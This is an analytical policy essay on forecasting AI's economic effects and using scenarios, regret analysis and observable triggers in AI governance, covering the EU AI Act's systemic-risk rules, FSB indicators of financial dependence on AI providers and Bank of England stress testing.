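Even in the rapid-progress scenario, the economists' forecasts stay within historical experience. They expect economic growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s and a fall in the share of adults who work or look for work from 62% to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of that fall, or some 10 million jobs, to AI. The participants from AI companies and policy organisations expect growth of 5.3% a year in the same scenario.

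The study also broke down the variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 by source. Finding out which scenario had come true would remove only about 5% of it. Each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario accounts for another 79%, and disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy accounts for 16%. Disagreement about how capable AI will be accounts for just 0.3%. Some of the 16% may be hidden disagreement about capability, since two people can imagine different things when they read "rapid progress". But the difference between 16% and 0.3% is large enough to suggest that signposts about capability are of little use for predicting growth, and that analysts should pay more attention to how companies use AI and what it does to their productivity.

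For example, suppose an observation is three times as likely under rapid progress as under either of the other two scenarios. It raises the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 33%, but the growth forecast only from 2.47% to 2.65%.

There are three reasons to be cautious about these results. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, but only 121 are in the final sample. Participants saw historical data next to each question, which may have kept their answers close to the past. Two of the three scenarios won't happen, so nobody will be able to score the forecasts that depend on them.

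Conditional forecasts can also mislead when the condition is a policy. Governments would be more likely to pay for retraining if many people were losing their jobs, so forecasts that assume a retraining programme might show high unemployment even if the programme helped. Karger and colleagues therefore told participants to ignore the circumstances in which a government might adopt a policy and estimate only the policy's effect. The economists' median estimate was that a retraining programme would raise labour force participation by half a percentage point by 2030. They expected a universal basic income of $1,000 a month to lower it by two percentage points, with or without rapid AI progress.

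### Comparing policies by regret

An official who has to act before anyone knows which scenario is coming can ask how much each policy would lose by being wrong. The regret of a policy in a scenario is

regret = (result of the best policy for that scenario) − (result of the chosen policy).

The table compares three policies, using invented scores for how well each would turn out. Regrets are in brackets.

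| Policy | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and see | 10 (0) | 6 (2) | −30 (40) | 40 |
| Build capacity to test and monitor AI | 7 (3) | 8 (0) | 0 (10) | 10 |
| Impose strict safety rules now | −2 (12) | 5 (3) | 10 (0) | 12 |

One common rule is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which here is building capacity. The rule needs no probabilities, so it suits exploratory scenarios that have none attached. But it gives a lot of power to whoever picks the scenarios. If the table left out rapid progress, waiting would have the smallest maximum regret, at 2. The result also depends on the scores. If strict rules scored 1 instead of −2 under slow progress, their maximum regret would be 9, the smallest of any policy.

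If the official has probabilities for the scenarios, they can minimise average regret instead, which always leads to the same choice as maximising the average score. Suppose the chances of slow and moderate progress stay in the ratio the economists gave. Waiting is then best only if rapid progress has less than a 1% chance. Building capacity is best between 1% and about 36%, and strict rules are best above that. The official doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 10% or 25%, since building capacity is best in both cases.

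Convergence Analysis argues that scenario planning can identify the right questions to forecast, and this table is an example. The useful forecast here is whether the chance of rapid progress is above or below about a third, because the best policy changes at that point. One observation that is three times as likely under rapid progress as otherwise would raise the economists' 14% to 33%, just below the threshold. A second, independent one would raise it to 59%. The official can decide in advance that two such observations will be enough to justify strict rules.

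### RAND's advice on triggers

Sarma and colleagues recommend something close to this in their review of forecasting methods for RAND. They distinguish investments worth making in every scenario, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to evaluate AI systems, from policies that make sense only on certain timelines. For example, strict safety rules in the near future make sense if powerful AI is coming soon, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense if it isn't. They advise officials to set observable triggers for reassessing such policies. Their examples include AI that can complete several-week software projects without help and AI systems carrying out more than half of AI research.

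The right trigger depends on what the policy is for. Sarma and colleagues think that security measures should respond to what a model can do in tests, because a model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous even before it goes on sale. Policies for workers can mostly wait for observable changes in employment and wages. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge, however, that governments need years to pass laws and set up programmes for retraining or better unemployment insurance. Governments therefore have to build those programmes before the trigger is met and use the trigger only to expand them.

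The review gives trends in compute and investment high ratings for robustness, and predictions of specific dates and economic effects low ones. These ratings describe how consistent and independent the evidence is, not how accurate it has been. Language models drafted most of the review's text, with people directing, checking and revising it.

AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, yet no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. Each time, people argued about what the milestone meant. In their review, Sarma and colleagues therefore advise against "trip wires" that would set off an automatic response, and see indicators mainly as a way to organise regular assessment.

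That is sensible, but it weakens the case for triggers. If officials can reinterpret every threshold once AI has crossed it, they are like an analyst who chooses signposts after seeing what happened. A reasonable compromise would make the review automatic but leave the response open. For instance, a government could commit to publishing a decision within 60 days of the trigger, with reasons if it decides to do nothing.

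Someone also has to be able to tell when AI has reached a trigger. Only the developers know how much of their research AI does, and Sarma and colleagues expect individual companies to be reluctant to publish such figures while their competitors don't. METR's study of Anthropic shows that an outside organisation can get access. But the study measured how fast the models were improving, not the share of research that AI did, so it would not have shown whether Anthropic had passed RAND's 50% mark.

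### The EU's rules for systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses indicators as legal triggers. Developers of general-purpose models have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act defines as risks that are specific to the most capable models and could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, but can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk.

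The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, compute, test results and number of users. A model counts as having a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

The two numbers measure different things. Training compute is a proxy for capability that becomes less accurate as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third every year (an illustrative rate), a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 could be matched in 2026 with about 1.1 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold, and the annex lets it designate an efficient model in the meantime. But the Commission has to decide on each designation individually, whereas the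 presumption applies automatically.

The number of business users comes closer to measuring dependence, but it doesn't show how much those businesses would lose if the model failed or how easily they could switch to another. Ten thousand firms that use a model to draft emails count the same as ten thousand that use it to run their payments. Firms that reach the model through another company's software may not be counted.

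Once a model is in the category, its developer has to assess and reduce the risks. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one voluntary way to comply. Meta refused to sign it that month. Developers that sign the chapter on safety and security have to cover at least four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each danger, they write scenarios of how their model could lead to harm. They use these scenarios and test results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, in words or in numbers.

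Signatories also define levels of risk in terms of measurable capabilities, decide in advance what they will do when a model reaches each level, and estimate when that will happen. This procedure combines a scenario, a signpost and a forecast. Its main weakness is that the developer writes the scenario, chooses the level and runs most of the tests. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to set the level slightly above what the model can do.

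The scenarios are also much narrower than those of the Government Office for Science. Each follows a path from one model to one kind of harm, so they work best for dangers such as a cyberattack. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe comes from many models and many organisations acting at once. A developer could assess its own model carefully and still find no point at which the model causes that outcome.

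### Measuring dependence on AI in finance

Financial regulators have gone further in measuring who relies on whom. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national regulators, and the FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) proposes a long list of indicators. Several concern dependence on outside suppliers:

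- the share of a bank's AI applications that come from other companies
- the number of critical services that rely on one AI provider or on closely connected ones
- the number of systemically important institutions that use outside AI for critical operations
- the cost and performance of alternative models, as a guide to how easily banks could switch

These indicators suit the question better than market shares because they separate critical uses from trivial ones and take account of substitutes, but they are difficult to collect. When banks modify an outside model, some describe it as a third party's and others as their own. If ten banks adapt the same model and five call it "internally developed", a regulator will count only half of the banks that depend on it. Fewer than half of the authorities that answered the FSB's survey collect data every year, and none collect it more often. Britain's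 main source, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), is a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority run every two years.

The hardest danger to measure is that AI systems might all trade in the same direction. The FSB has no direct indicator for this and suggests proxies, such as counting how many institutions use each model. It also cites a working paper by Qiang Cheng and colleagues, who found that trading volume and price movements were associated with ChatGPT outages. Because outages usually happen for reasons unrelated to the stock market, studying them is closer to an experiment than comparing heavy and light users would be. The study shows that some investors rely on ChatGPT, but it doesn't show what they would do in a crash.

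A stress test addresses that second question. Parliament's Treasury Committee told the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests, and accused them of a "wait and see" approach. The Bank's deputy governor for financial stability rejected the accusation in April. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) agreed that stress tests and scenarios are valuable for understanding AI, but did not promise a separate AI test. She wrote that the Bank was using scenarios to explore how AI could affect the economy and adding AI to its cyber and operational tests. It was also working with other countries to simulate when AI trading agents would start to copy one another.

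By December 2026, the Bank had firm plans to test operational risks from AI but not market risks. Its 2027 test of operational resilience, which covers cyberattacks and disrupted services, will include threats from frontier AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank might also make AI the subject of its next system-wide exploratory scenario, in which many kinds of financial firm respond to the same imagined shock. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that this was one of several options and that the Bank had not decided.

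A system-wide test matters because a weakness that firms share is hard to see in any one of them. Suppose ten banks each handle a tenth of all payments, and any nine of them can cover for the tenth. Testing the failure of one bank at a time would reveal no problem. But if six of them rely on the same AI provider, an outage there would stop 60% of payments, and the other four couldn't cover for them. The Bank of England could use the FSB's count of critical services per provider to choose which outage to simulate, and the simulation would show how much damage it does. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) strengthens the case for such a test by warning that common technologies and providers are deepening the connections between firms.

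The current system-wide exercise, which covers private markets such as lending by investment funds, uses a scenario in which AI companies lose value and AI development is held back during a deep global recession. In the Citrini scenario, by contrast, the damage comes from AI that works too well. Breeden notes that borrowing to build AI infrastructure is growing quickly, and that private lenders are increasingly exposed to software companies that AI could disrupt. A lender with both kinds of loan could lose money whether AI disappoints or succeeds, so a test that covers only disappointment will miss part of the risk.

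For the first danger, the Bank of England estimates that a hypothetical fall in AI shares could take as much as 2.2 percentage points off British GDP, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026). This conditional forecast doesn't include a probability that the fall will happen, and it could share the weaknesses of the pre-2008 stress tests.

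Regulators cannot always act on the results. Since November 2024, British regulators have had rules for overseeing "critical third parties", outside suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The rules apply to a company only after the finance ministry designates it, and in April Breeden wrote that the ministry had not yet designated any. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Treasury Committee wanted the major AI and cloud companies designated by the end of 2026 and criticised the ministry for not committing to that date. Unlike the EU's rules, which use a compute threshold, the British rules have no number that brings a company in automatically, so even clear evidence that the financial system depends on a company leads to oversight only if ministers designate it.
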